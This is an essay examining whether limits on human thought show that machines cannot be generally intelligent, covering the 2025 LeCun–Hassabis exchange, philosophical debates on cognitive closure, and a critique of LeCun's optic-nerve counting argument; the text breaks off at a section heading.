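# Do the Limits of Human Thought Show That Machines Cannot Be Generally Intelligent?

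## The argument from human limits and the claims it contains

The argument from human limits, made in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), holds that human intelligence is not general because there are problems and ideas that humans cannot even conceive. Its boldest versions conclude that general intelligence in a machine is impossible or that the phrase is meaningless. The current round of the debate began on 15 December, when Shwartz-Ziv and Roush (2025) released a long interview with Yann LeCun on their AI research podcast, *The Information Bottleneck*. LeCun told them that humans are general only over the problems they can imagine.

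LeCun has also said, more bluntly, that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that humans' sense of being general is "simply an illusion", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun is one of the founders of deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for that work. At the time of the interview, he was leaving Meta after twelve years. By the time of a later report in The Decoder, he was at AMI Labs, the company he started.

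The argument calls human generality an illusion because we judge it only by problems we can think of. Suppose someone lists all the problems she can think of, finds that people can make some headway on most of them, and concludes that the human mind is general. Her list leaves out any problem that humans can't imagine, so it would look equally reassuring whether there were no such problems or billions. This argument seems right to me as far as it goes. It removes one reason to believe that humans are general but gives no reason to believe that they aren't, because a mind with no gaps would produce the same reassuring list.

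LeCun had been making this point since at least 2019, when Lex Fridman, who interviews scientists and engineers, asked him about tests for human-level AI. In the clip released as the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun objected to the term "artificial general intelligence" because it implies that human intelligence is general, when in his view it is "very, very specialized". He estimated, starting from the fibres of the optic nerve, how few of the possible visual patterns a brain could learn to recognise. He then gave the example of a container of gas. Physicists describe a gas with a few numbers, its pressure (P), volume (V), amount (n) and temperature (T), which are related by the equation PV = nRT, where R is a constant. They leave out the position and momentum of every molecule, and they call this missing information "entropy". LeCun added that the molecules might be moving in some strongly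 structured way that humans are "not wired to perceive".

Fridman objected that he was impressed by people's ability to learn in so many different domains and connect what they learn, even if that falls short of being "arbitrarily general". They ended close to the 2025 wording, that humans are general over what they can imagine, which is a tiny part of what is possible. LeCun said he was content with "human-level" as the replacement term.

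### The exchange of December 2025

The public reaction in 2025 was much stronger than the reaction to the 2019 conversation. Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who is co-founder and chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence".

Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. He connected this with the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged evenly over all possible problems. He still called brains "extremely general", arguing that a system of their type could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data.

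The two also argued over chess. LeCun had used it as plain evidence of human narrowness, since people lack the memory to search through the tree of possible moves and so play badly compared with machines. Hassabis replied that the amazing thing was that humans had invented chess, along with science and the 747, and that a player like Magnus Carlsen could do so well with a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering. They disagree over what to measure. LeCun compares human play with the best possible play at one fixed task, while Hassabis looks at how many new kinds of task humans have taken up. Neither measure bears on ideas that humans cannot conceive, since people can conceive of chess perfectly well even though they play it worse than computers do.

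Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, then sided with Hassabis. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* reported that his post read "Demis is right". The post brought the dispute to a larger audience but didn't add a new argument.

LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, since he objects to people using "general" to mean "human-level". LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss the same point at greater length in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation. LeCun says there that by AGI people really mean human-level AI, and that the term carries a hidden assumption that human intelligence is general, whereas evolution fitted it to what the species needed to survive. His evidence is again mostly about performance. A $30 gadget can beat its owner at chess, and computers long ago took over calculating logarithm tables,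 which used to be a career for mathematicians.

He is partly right that the disagreement is about words. Both men accept that no finite system does equally well at everything and that humans can do a great many things. Whether that makes humans "general" depends on how one uses the word. But how much a brain can learn, and how much time and memory it needs to do so, are factual questions whose answers don't depend on the definition.

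The dispute is also separate from LeCun's view, expressed in the same interview, that enlarging large language models (LLMs) will never produce human-level intelligence. LLMs are the systems behind current chatbots, and they learn by predicting text. A person can accept that view and reject everything LeCun says about the word "general", and in January 2026 Hassabis came close to doing so. Fortune (2026) reported that both men, speaking separately at the World Economic Forum in Davos, denied that LLMs were a path to human-level intelligence, with Hassabis describing current systems as "nowhere near" it. He was not pessimistic about the goal, and by July, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*, he was arguing that AGI could arrive within "a few short years".

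### What the words mean

To conceive an idea is to be able to form the thought, which requires having or being able to acquire the concepts that make it up. To grasp an idea is to understand how its parts fit together and why it would be true. To know a truth is, roughly, to believe it on good enough grounds. A person can fail at any one of these while succeeding at another. Most people can conceive and grasp the claim that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but nobody knows whether it is true. A schoolchild can know on a teacher's word that clocks run slower near a heavy body without grasping why.

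The argument from human limits needs a failure of the first kind, and LeCun's gas example shows how easily the other kinds can be mistaken for it. Nobody knows where each molecule in a flask of air is, but anyone who has learned basic physics can conceive of a molecule having a position and a speed, so this is ordinary ignorance on an enormous scale. LeCun also suggested that the motion might have a structure that humans are not wired to perceive. This comes closer to what the argument needs, provided that humans could never form the concept of that structure by any route, including instruments and mathematics. Humans are not wired to perceive radio waves either, yet physicists conceive of them without trouble. LeCun offered the hidden structure as a possibility and gave no evidence that it exists.

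General intelligence is the ability to learn and do a wide range of tasks, but the parties disagree about how wide that range must be. The widest reading is universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every computable environment, meaning every situation whose behaviour a computer program could in principle generate. Human-level intelligence is much narrower. It requires performing at least as well as humans across the tasks humans can do. A pocket calculator outperforms everyone at long division but lacks human-level intelligence because it can do only a small part of what humans can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general intelligence in whichever sense the speaker intends, so two people who both deny that AGI is possible may be denying different things.

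### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. There are ideas that humans cannot conceive.
2. A general intelligence would have no such gaps.
3. So humans are not generally intelligent.
4. So machines cannot be generally intelligent either.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 if "general" keeps the same meaning throughout, so anyone who calls humans generally intelligent must reject step 1 or step 2. Hassabis challenges step 2 by distinguishing general from universal intelligence, which allows a general intelligence to have weaknesses. His claim about what brains could learn in principle also casts doubt on step 1.

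Step 4 does not follow from step 3. That humans lack an ability is no reason, taken alone, to think that machines lack it, as LeCun's own chess gadget shows. Step 4 needs another premise. One candidate is that machines inherit human gaps, perhaps because humans design them and train them on human writing. That is a claim about where machines get their abilities, and it needs its own evidence. The other candidate is that every finite mind has gaps. With this premise the conclusion follows, because a machine would be a finite mind and a general intelligence has no gaps. But step 1 is then unnecessary, and human limits serve only as an illustration.

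The word "general" is also ambiguous, and no single reading makes both the argument's intermediate steps sensible and its conclusion alarming. If it means "universal", step 2 is true more or less by definition, but step 4 denies only that a machine could do well at everything. If it means "human-level", step 3 becomes the absurd claim that humans fall short of the human level.

Some people conclude that general intelligence is meaningless, and LeCun did say that the concept "makes absolutely no sense". Taken literally, this undermines the argument, because if "general" had no meaning, "humans are not generally intelligent" would have none either, and step 3 could not be true. A more charitable reading, which also fits his remarks about vocabulary, is that the word has a clear enough meaning but is a bad name for what people apply it to.

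### The weak and the strong conclusion

Step 4 contains two conclusions. The weak conclusion is that no finite mind, human or machine, can do well at every possible task. The strong conclusion is that machines cannot match or exceed humans at everything humans can do.

The weak conclusion is true, and it takes only a guessing game to show it. Let the task be to predict the next digit in a series of 0s and 1s, and take any predictor that follows a fixed rule. Call it P. Now build a series by working out, at each step, what P will guess from the digits so far, and writing down the other digit. In symbols, if s₁, …, sₙ are the digits so far, the next one is

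sₙ₊₁ = 1 − P(s₁, …, sₙ).

P is wrong every time. The series is still perfectly orderly, and a second predictor that contains a copy of P's rule and reverses each guess gets every digit right. Guessing at random doesn't help P either. If each digit written down is the one P is less likely to guess, P will be right at most half the time on average. The same construction works against every machine, and against a person if her guesses follow any law, even a law of chance. It doesn't require anyone to find an inconceivable idea first, and a person can understand it in a minute.

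The weak conclusion could be true even if the strong one is false. Suppose a machine translates, drives, cooks, proves theorems and does everything else that humans do at least as well as the best of them. It is then given a message that someone has scrambled with a random key as long as the message, used once and then destroyed. The machine can only guess at the contents, because every text of that length fits the scrambled version equally well. It therefore does badly at this task, as the weak conclusion requires. But no human can read the message either, and the machine still matches or beats humans at everything they can do, contrary to the strong conclusion.

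The story shows that the strong conclusion does not follow from the weak one by logic alone, though it leaves open whether anyone will build such a machine. LeCun does not make that inference, since he expects machines to equal humans in every domain eventually. But he also observes that most people say "AGI" when they mean human-level AI, and someone who uses the term that way may well draw the strong conclusion on hearing that general intelligence does not exist.

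The strong conclusion could still be true for other reasons. Perhaps some human abilities depend on living tissue, or on growing up in a body, in a way that no machine could reproduce. Those arguments would be about how humans come to have these abilities, and someone could make them while believing that humans could conceive any idea.

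## Whether there are ideas that humans cannot conceive

The argument from human limits starts from the claim that there are ideas humans cannot conceive. Philosophers debated this claim long before LeCun took it up, mostly because some of them suspected that humans would never be able to explain consciousness. The best-known version comes from the British philosopher Colin McGinn, who introduced the term "cognitive closure" in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or a theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp the property or understand the theory.

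### What cognitive closure requires

The definition applies to types of mind, such as the rat's, the monkey's or the human's. A woman who gives up on calculus after three failed courses is not an example, because other people with the same type of mind learn calculus.

Closure also has to be permanent, so an idea that humans lack today is closed to them only if no amount of looking, reasoning or teaching would give it to them. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, distinguishes what a person can conceive now from what she could come to conceive, using the example of someone who has never seen snow. She may be unable to think that snow is falling, but she would be able to after a winter abroad.

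The obstacle must also lie in the mind itself. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, point out that humans cannot observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, but neither could any other creature in the same place, however clever. Even a godlike mind could not predict with certainty the outcome of a truly random process. These limits come from the world, so they are not evidence of a limit specific to human thought.

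McGinn distinguished cognitive closure from perceptual closure, the inability to sense something. Humans can't sense radio waves, for instance, but they conceived of them by reasoning about what would explain the things they could sense. McGinn imagined a mind without that ability and called it a "Humean mind", after the 18th-century philosopher David Hume, who held that all ideas are copies of sense impressions. A Humean mind could notice that a gas presses harder on its container when heated and wonder why, but it would stay puzzled because it could never think of molecules. A mind can therefore recognise a problem while being closed to the answer. The answer would still be real, since molecules don't depend on anyone's ability to think of them.

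McGinn drew on the linguist Noam Chomsky, who divides questions into problems, which humans could in principle solve even if they haven't yet, and mysteries, whose answers are permanently beyond human abilities. Chomsky reasons by analogy with language. He holds that children are born with a language faculty whose particular structure lets it learn human languages but prevents it from learning other possible languages. He suspects that the abilities that make people good at some kinds of thinking also make them bad at others.

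The philosopher Jerry Fodor took a similar view, which he called "epistemic boundedness." He held that any mind with a definite structure will have limits on what it can think. McGinn supports this view in *Brain Specialization and Cognitive Closure* by arguing that the visual cortex can't do every mental task and the heart can't do every bodily one, so it would be odd if the brain as a whole could think everything.

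The argument from structure does not by itself show that there are ideas humans cannot conceive. Written numerals have a definite structure, consisting of ten digits and a rule about their positions, yet they can express every whole number. No finite string of digits gives the square root of two exactly, but people could only discover this by studying how numerals work, not merely by knowing that they have a structure. The human mind surely also has some limits, but it takes a further argument to show that they rule out whole ideas rather than making people slow, forgetful or prone to mistakes.

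### Consciousness as a proposed case

McGinn offered such an argument about consciousness. He assumed that some natural property of the brain, P, explains why brains produce experiences, since the alternative would be a miracle. He then went through the ways humans might arrive at the concept of P and argued that none works.

Introspection shows people what pain feels like or how yellow looks, but not how these experiences depend on the brain. According to McGinn, it also limits people to concepts of the kinds of experience they have themselves, so a man born blind can't grasp what it is like to see red, and no human can grasp what a bat experiences when it finds its way by echoes. A full theory of how brains produce experience would explain the bat's experience as well as ours, so anyone who understood the theory would understand what the bat's experience is like. Since humans can't do that,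 McGinn concluded, they can't have the full theory either.

Studying the brain doesn't help either, in his view. The senses present things laid out in space, and no arrangement of things in space seems able to explain why there is experience. Scientists can form concepts of things they can't sense, but McGinn held that they do this by extending concepts they already have. They arrived at the molecule, for example, by imagining something like an ordinary object, only much smaller. To explain physical observations of the brain, they will need only more physical concepts. Consciousness isn't among those observations, so they would never lead a scientist to the property that explains it.

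McGinn did not think that P had to be complicated. Consciousness appeared early in evolution, so the true theory might be quite simple, and our descendants could grow much larger brains without getting any closer to it if they still formed concepts in the same way. He distinguished relative closure, which holds for some types of mind, from absolute closure, which holds for every possible mind. Elementary arithmetic is relatively closed, since armadillos can't do it and humans can. He left open which kind applies to consciousness.

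McGinn's argument that neither introspection nor observation of the brain can reach P doesn't show that theorists who combine the two must fail. Researchers who study consciousness record brain activity while people report what they feel, so their data include experiences as well as physical events. When answering a different objection, McGinn conceded that people can make sense of a connection between two things they know through different faculties.

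History also gives a reason for caution. In the 17th century, John Locke concluded that humans would never have a true science of matter, because their ideas of matter depend so heavily on the senses. McGinn cited Locke as a forerunner but admitted that Locke now looks wrong about physics. He called the long failure to explain consciousness "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". The American philosopher Thomas Nagel (1998) describes his own position as close to McGinn's "but without his pessimism". He thinks that an adequate understanding of the brain would let us see the brain as tasting chocolate, which is inconceivable at the moment. Under Edward's distinction, being unable to conceive of something at the moment puts us in the same position as the woman who has never seen snow.

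### The analogy with animals

Even if McGinn is wrong about consciousness, there might be something else that humans cannot conceive. The usual argument for this is an analogy with other animals. A monkey can grasp some things that a rat can't, but it can't grasp what an electron is. Human brains also evolved, with their own strengths and weaknesses, so it would be surprising if we could grasp everything. There may be properties that are beyond us in the way that electrons are beyond monkeys.

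*On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (Demircioglu, 2016, *Minds and Machines*) compares this to an argument by the 18th-century philosopher Thomas Reid. Reid noted that other planets resemble the Earth in some ways, such as being lit by the sun and having moons, and inferred that they might have life. An argument like this can show that a hypothesis deserves to be taken seriously, but not that it is true. It also depends on the similarity being relevant. For example, the fact that one good book has a green cover is a very weak reason to expect the next green book to be good.

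The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel object that the analogy between monkeys and humans fails because humans have language. Humans can ask about consciousness, free will and anything else that puzzles them, while monkeys can't even ask what an electron is. Both philosophers think this difference is decisive.

Dennett starts from the idea that people can in principle understand every grammatical sentence of their language. He then imagines the Library of Babel, which contains every possible book. One of these books must be the best statement of the solution to the problem of free will that is possible in short English sentences and fewer than five hundred pages. If we can understand each sentence, he asks, why couldn't we understand the book? Kriegel argues more abstractly that understanding a question already means understanding its possible answers, so it makes no sense to say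 that humans can formulate a question but not its answer.

Neither argument seems strong enough. The Library of Babel also contains the best account of general relativity in words that a four-year-old knows, but that account may still be bad. The best English book on free will might be bad for the same reason, if the solution requires concepts that no English sentence conveys to human readers. Kriegel's principle works well for a question like "What time is it?", which nobody understands without knowing what sort of answer to expect, but it works badly for questions that ask for explanations. A child who asks why the sky is blue understands her question without knowing that the answer concerns the scattering of light.

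Demircioglu replies differently, by separating two kinds of closure in animals. Linguistic closure depends on being unable to understand questions. Dennett described a cartoon in which one hippopotamus tells another that it keeps thinking it's Tuesday. The joke works because no creature without language could have that thought. Non-linguistic closure would remain even if the animal could understand questions. Dennett and Kriegel may be right that humans escape linguistic closure, but Demircioglu thinks their objection does not affect the analogy from non-linguistic closure.

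For example, a dog presumably doesn't know what it is like to perceive the world through echoes, as a bat does. Teaching the dog English wouldn't help, since English speakers don't know either. (Dennett would deny that this is a permanent limit for humans.) Demircioglu even grants that humans can frame a question about any property. Somebody who asks "What is that property that theoretical physicists call 'space-time'?" has asked about space-time, even if they know nothing about it beyond its name. Framing a question therefore requires very little understanding, which weakens any argument that humans can answer questions because they can ask them.

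The reply only partly rescues the analogy. It works best for experiences, where language is irrelevant, and Demircioglu finds it unclear whether McGinn's property P would belong to the linguistic or the non-linguistic kind. Language does matter for scientific and mathematical ideas, since it's a large part of how humans came to conceive of electrons. If language and the tools people build with it were enough to reach every idea, as the physicist David Deutsch implies when he claims that humans can explain anything explicable, we could infer little about our own position from the rat's. If they merely take us much further than the monkey, the analogy holds. We can't tell which is true from the comparison with animals alone.

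### Stating a theory without grasping it

Some ideas seem impossible to grasp even to people who have learned to work with them. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn confuses this with true closure, because the word "understand" has two meanings.

In their terms, humans are representationally closed to a property if they can never produce a true theory of it. They are psychologically closed to a theory if they can never grasp it intuitively. People can intuitively grasp a false theory. They once found it obvious that the sun moves around the Earth, and they understood Ptolemy's astronomy perfectly well. They might also have a true theory that never feels as if it makes sense.

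Quantum mechanics is Vlerick and Boudry's main example of a true theory that resists intuition. It lets particles be in a superposition, a combination of states that common sense would treat as alternatives. A standard textbook case shows how strange this is and how little the strangeness interferes with the theory. Physicists fire electrons one at a time at a screen behind a barrier with two slits. For each spot on the screen, the theory assigns a number called an amplitude to each slit: ψ₁ for the first slit and ψ₂ for the second. With only the first slit open, the chance of an electron landing on the spot is proportional to |ψ₁|². With both slits open, one has to add the amplitudes before squaring:

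|ψ₁ + ψ₂|² = |ψ₁|² + |ψ₂|² + 2 Re(ψ₁*ψ₂).

If electrons behaved like tiny bullets, the chances would add up and the last term would be missing. But at some spots ψ₂ = −ψ₁, so the total is zero. Electrons land there when only one slit is open, but never when both are. Most people find this baffling, yet a student can learn the calculation in an afternoon, and experiments confirm the result.

Vlerick and Boudry quote a remark attributed to the physicist Richard Feynman, that anyone who thinks they understand quantum mechanics doesn't understand it. They take this to mean that a person who finds the theory intuitive has probably replaced it with something else. Boudry (2017), in *Are there "mysteries" that will forever baffle us?*, concludes more generally that people can gather accurate knowledge about a phenomenon that bewilders them. He and Vlerick think scientists might one day write down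 and test the correct theory of consciousness, yet still find it eerie.

Physicists still disagree about what the equations of quantum mechanics imply about reality, and McGinn could say that being able to predict where electrons land isn't yet understanding why they land there. But the theory at least shows that people can form, state and reason about thoughts that they can't make intuitive, so quantum mechanics isn't inconceivable. Neither is infinity, since mathematicians handle it with precise rules whether or not they can picture it.

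The charge is half right as a criticism of McGinn. He invited readers to imagine something in the brain that would dispel their sense of mystery, and he treated their inability to do so as evidence. Vlerick and Boudry's distinction refutes this argument from bafflement. His argument about how scientists introduce new concepts is different, because it concerns which theories humans can produce, regardless of how those theories feel to them.

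In his 1993 book *Problems in Philosophy*, McGinn conjectures that humans understand things by breaking them into basic elements that combine according to laws, and that conscious states aren't combinations of brain parts in that way. Vlerick and Boudry mention this conjecture only in a note. If McGinn is right, the correct theory doesn't fit the format of human theories. He may well be wrong, but the distinction between the two kinds of understanding doesn't show that he is. Vlerick and Boudry grant that humans might still be closed to something.

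### Whether an untranslatable way of thinking makes sense

Vlerick and Boudry allow that some truths could be beyond human reach. The American philosopher Donald Davidson raised a more radical objection, that we can't even make sense of a way of thinking that is wholly closed to us. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973), he argued against the idea that different peoples, periods or species might see the world through completely different sets of concepts.

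Davidson tied concepts to language. Two speakers share a conceptual scheme if each can translate what the other says, so a completely alien scheme would be a language that we could never translate. We would need a reason to regard it as a language at all, and the usual reason given is that it organises the world or fits the world. Davidson compared organising the world to organising a closet, which means arranging the shoes and shirts inside it. If an alien language organises shoes and shirts, it shares a good deal with ours and we can begin to translate it.

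As for fitting the world, he argued that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory. The supposed alien scheme thus becomes a set of sentences that are "largely true but not translatable". To find out whether that description makes sense, Davidson turned to the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for each of its sentences, a statement of the following sort:

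"Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

The right-hand side translates the German sentence into English, so without a translation we would have nothing to put there. Davidson concluded that we don't understand truth in a language independently of translating that language, so we can't make sense of a whole body of truths that we could never translate.

Davidson also considered whether we could identify an alien scheme indirectly. Perhaps we could translate the language of Saturn, and the Saturnians could translate the language of Pluto, but we could not translate Plutonian. He replied that we would have to know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them correctly.

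Davidson's argument does much less damage to the claim that there are inconceivable ideas than it first seems to. The claim requires only that some ideas lie beyond us. Davidson accepted that one language can contain a word that nothing in another language matches, provided that most of the rest translates. Visitors might agree with us about rocks, weather and food, but also use one word that we never manage to learn. The shared background would give us good reason to think that the word means something. Davidson did hold that we could never be forced to describe this as a difference in concepts rather than opinion. But his conclusion was about what we could be in a position to judge, and there may be more in the world than we could recognise.

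Nagel answered Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), which Edward discusses at length. Nagel wanted to refute the view that whatever exists must be something humans could conceive. He considered people with a permanent mental age of nine, who would never understand some truths that we can, including much of mathematics. It seems easy to imagine beings whose understanding exceeds ours in the same way. If so, there could be truths that we can never understand.

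Edward complains that this shows only why it's natural to believe in such truths. Davidson had given a reason, based on Tarski, for departing from the natural view, and Nagel didn't address it. Edward compares Nagel to someone who tries to refute determinism by explaining why people believe in free will.

The complaint is fair, but the example can show more than Edward allows. Suppose a philosopher among the permanent nine-year-olds reads Davidson and concludes that her people could express any truth. We would know that she was wrong. If Davidson's reasoning proves that humans can conceive everything, it ought to prove the same for her people, which is false. Davidson would have to say either that his argument supports a more modest conclusion or that her language can express all our truths, even though none of its speakers would understand the resulting sentences.

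Edward recommends something like the second answer on Davidson's behalf, and he supports it with a story about chess. A child who knows the rules is watching a game when one of the players resigns. The other player could have forced checkmate in four moves. Both players try to explain how, first in words and then on the board, but the child doesn't understand. They test her and find that she can follow simpler checkmates but will never be able to follow this one. The explanation is too much for her even though she has all the concepts it uses, such as king and move.

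In Edward's view, humans might be in the child's position. Superior beings could state all their truths in English, as Davidson requires, and we still wouldn't understand some of them. This is a second way an idea could be beyond human thought. McGinn worried about missing concepts, whereas the child has all the concepts but can't put them together. This limit is less mysterious but harder to define precisely, because it comes in degrees. If the child has a pencil and checks one line of play at a time, she may be able to confirm that every defence fails. She would then know that the checkmate works without seeing all of it at once.

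### Why nobody can give an example

Spelling out an inconceivable idea would show that it was conceivable. This can make the whole subject look like nonsense. McGinn expected people to react this way, by trying to think of the unthinkable property, failing, and concluding that there is no such thing.

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of belief, and the distinction removes the apparent paradox. McGinn (2021), in *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re*, explains that someone can believe on general grounds that the tallest man in the world is over eight feet tall without having met him or knowing anything else about him. This is belief *de dicto*, which is about whoever fits the description. Belief *de re* is about a particular person or thing, and it requires more contact with it than a description provides. Similarly, one can believe that there are properties no human could grasp, and even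 describe one as "whatever it is about the brain that explains consciousness", without grasping the property itself.

Some descriptions, however, describe nothing that exists. Vlerick and Boudry suggest that looking for the natural principle by which mind emerges from matter might be like trying to explain how an eternal soul enters and leaves a mortal body. That explanation doesn't exist, so failing to find it wouldn't reveal a limit of human thought. Nobody could give an example of an inconceivable idea even if such ideas existed, so any evidence for them has to be indirect.

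McGinn's *Cognitive Closure Generalized* lists several known weaknesses of human thinking, including a tiny short-term memory and trouble with long sentences. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" is grammatical, but most people can't follow it at first. With a pencil, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died. These weaknesses show what a person can't do unaided, and people get around many of them. Dennett made a similar point about computers in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, his 1991 review of a book by McGinn. He wrote that computers had made it possible to consider hypotheses that a philosopher might have called "inconceivable" a few years earlier.

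Questions that resist every attempt for centuries are also weak evidence. They may be hard or confused, or people may have lacked the right instruments, as with Locke and the science of matter. *The end of inquiry?* suggests that science might stop suddenly, as if it had hit a brick wall, or slow down gradually, as if it were stuck in a swamp. The gradual slowdown would be harder to interpret, because if progress in a field merely became slower and more expensive, scientists could not easily tell whether they were approaching a permanent limit or just needed more time.

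The optimists' best evidence is the history of science. The ideas that the Earth moves, that invisible organisms can kill people and that solid objects are mostly empty space all once contradicted common sense. Boudry and Vlerick argue that scientists extend both what they can represent and what they find intuitive, and that there is "no good reason to suspect the existence of an outer wall". This history does show that earlier limits weren't final, but it can't show that no limits remain, because it includes only ideas that humans were able to conceive.

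Better evidence would come from meeting a mind that succeeds where people fail. Suppose it predicted earthquakes years ahead and patiently tried to teach the best geologists how, but they could only check its predictions and never learned to make or understand them. The geologists would be like the child at the chessboard. They would still have to rule out bad teaching and insufficient time, but a failure that persisted through many teachers and generations would be hard to explain unless the ideas were ones humans cannot conceive. No human has met such a mind, although some people expect machines to provide one.

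The bat's experience comes closest to an identified example of an idea that humans cannot conceive. If McGinn is right about concepts of experience, humans can never grasp what it is like to perceive by echoes, though they can describe it from outside. But people lack this sensation because they lack a sense, and the dispute with Dennett over whether they miss any fact at all remains open. The example would be weak support for the claim as LeCun uses it, that humans are incapable of some whole range of problems or theories.

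So there may be ideas that humans cannot conceive. Davidson's argument doesn't rule out a few such ideas, and the objections from language fail. Biology makes it reasonable to guess that they probably exist, but this guess assumes, without proof, that language, mathematics and instruments can't make up for whatever human brains lack. Nobody has identified a particular theory or scientific concept that humans could never have.

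## What counting possible tasks shows about brains and machines

LeCun's main evidence that humans are specialised is a calculation about the optic nerve, the bundle of roughly a million fibres that carries signals from an eye to the brain. He counts the tasks that a visual system could face in principle and works out that a brain could learn only a tiny fraction of them. This argument doesn't require an example of an idea humans can't conceive, which nobody can give.

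### The optic-nerve calculation

If a nerve has only three fibres, each either on or off, it can send the brain 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns, from 000 to 111. A yes-or-no task requires an answer to every pattern, just as someone looking for cats must say yes or no to every picture. With two possible answers for each of the eight patterns, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tasks. One is "say yes if at least two fibres are on". Another is "say yes to 000, 011 and 100, and no to the other five".

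In general, n fibres give 2ⁿ patterns and 2^(2ⁿ) yes-or-no tasks. LeCun simplifies the real nerve by treating its fibres as on-off switches too. A million of them can form 2^1,000,000 patterns, or about 10^301,030, while the observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms. The number of tasks is then 2^(2^1,000,000), which has too many digits for anyone to write out.

For the brain, the later version of the calculation assumes 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and allows 32 bits to describe each one. That makes 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so the brain has at most 2^(3.2×10^15) different settings. If each setting produces one way of answering all the patterns, the share of tasks that some setting could perform is at most

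2^(3.2×10^15) ÷ 2^(2^1,000,000) = 2^(3.2×10^15 − 2^1,000,000).

The exponent is a sixteen-digit number minus one with 301,030 digits, which is so far below zero that the share of possible functions a human brain can represent is effectively zero. More generous assumptions about synapses wouldn't change this. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, write in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that humans can represent only "an infinitesimal fraction" of the possible functions.

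In the 2019 AI Podcast clip, LeCun gave 2^1,000,000 as the number of tasks, but that is the number of patterns. The same mistake in the small example would give 8 tasks instead of 256. His argument would fail with this number, because a brain's 2^(3.2×10^15) possible settings would be far more than enough for every task. The correct number of tasks, 2^(2^1,000,000), restores his conclusion that a brain has too few.

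### The same count for a computer

The calculation applies to any memory, whether or not it is made of nerve cells. A computer with one bit of memory for every atom in the observable universe would have at most 2^(10^80) settings, a tiny fraction of the 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks on a million fibres. To be able to hold whichever of these tasks it was given, it would need one bit for each possible pattern on the fibres, or about 10^301,030 bits.

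For the brain, the possible tasks outnumber the settings once there are 52 fibres, because 2^52 is the first power of two above 3.2 × 10^15. A grid of 52 black or white squares, smaller than a chessboard, is enough. Even with the vastly larger memory of the computer the size of the universe, the number rises only to 266.

The guessing game established the weak conclusion that no finite mind can do well at every possible task. The count adds that every finite system fails at nearly all of them. But it doesn't support the strong conclusion that machines cannot match humans at everything humans can do. The count limits how many tasks a system can do well at, not which ones, so a machine could do well at every task a brain can and many more.

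### Whether failing at these tasks is failing to conceive an idea

Nearly all the counted tasks are lists of answers with no pattern. Mathematicians measure this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of digits. A million zeros have low complexity, since a short program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because the shortest program that prints them is about as long as the list itself.

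Counting also proves that most strings are like the coin tosses. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs at least k bits shorter than n bits. Each program produces at most one string, so the share of strings that can be shortened by k bits or more is below 2^(1−k). For k = 100, that is less than one string in 10^29. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues use this bound in their work on machine learning, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). A task on the optic nerve is a string of 2^1,000,000 answers, so almost every such task has no description much shorter than the complete list.

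In a smaller task of this sort, an engineer has a panel of twenty switches, which can form 1,048,576 patterns. She tosses a coin for each pattern to decide whether a lamp should light, and prints the results in a book. Hardly anyone could memorise the book, so people would do badly at predicting the lamp without it. But they would know exactly what the task was, and anybody who could read would get every answer right with the book open. They lack memory rather than a concept. There is nothing more to understand about the lamp, so a superior mind that had memorised the whole book would not understand it any better.

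LeCun could reply that a few of the tasks outside the brain's reach might have a pattern, and that these are the ones he cares about. Such tasks may well exist, but counting can't show that they do. Fewer than 2^(10^15) tasks can be described in fewer than 10^15 bits, which is about as much text as 125 million long books contain. The limit on the brain is 2^(3.2×10^15) tasks, which is high enough to include all of these. Actual brains surely don't manage them all, but to find out which ones they miss, and why, we would have to look at how brains are built.

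The essayist SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares this kind of reasoning to a creationist argument about proteins. The creationist counts the possible proteins, notes that very few of them work, and concludes that life could never have found one that does. This would be right if evolution drew proteins at random, but evolution modifies working proteins, which tend to resemble one another. The proteins people use to see red and green, for example, are about 96% alike. Gyges says Iris van Rooij and co-authors make the same mistake about AI. As he describes it, they argue that no machine could learn from data to hold a fifteen-minute conversation, in part because such a conversation could involve about 10^270 situations. He answers that almost all of these situations are nonsense that no sensible method would consider, and that similar reasoning would rule out phone autocorrect.

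LeCun's inference is more careful than the creationist's. He claims, correctly, that brains can learn only a tiny fraction of the possible tasks, and he doesn't say that useful tasks are impossible to find. But when he calls people "ridiculously specialized" on this basis, he gives a task that consists of 10^301,030 coin tosses as much weight as recognising a face. By that standard, every finite object would be ridiculously specialised, including any machine that surpassed humans at everything they do.

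### Whether heat is the name for what humans cannot perceive

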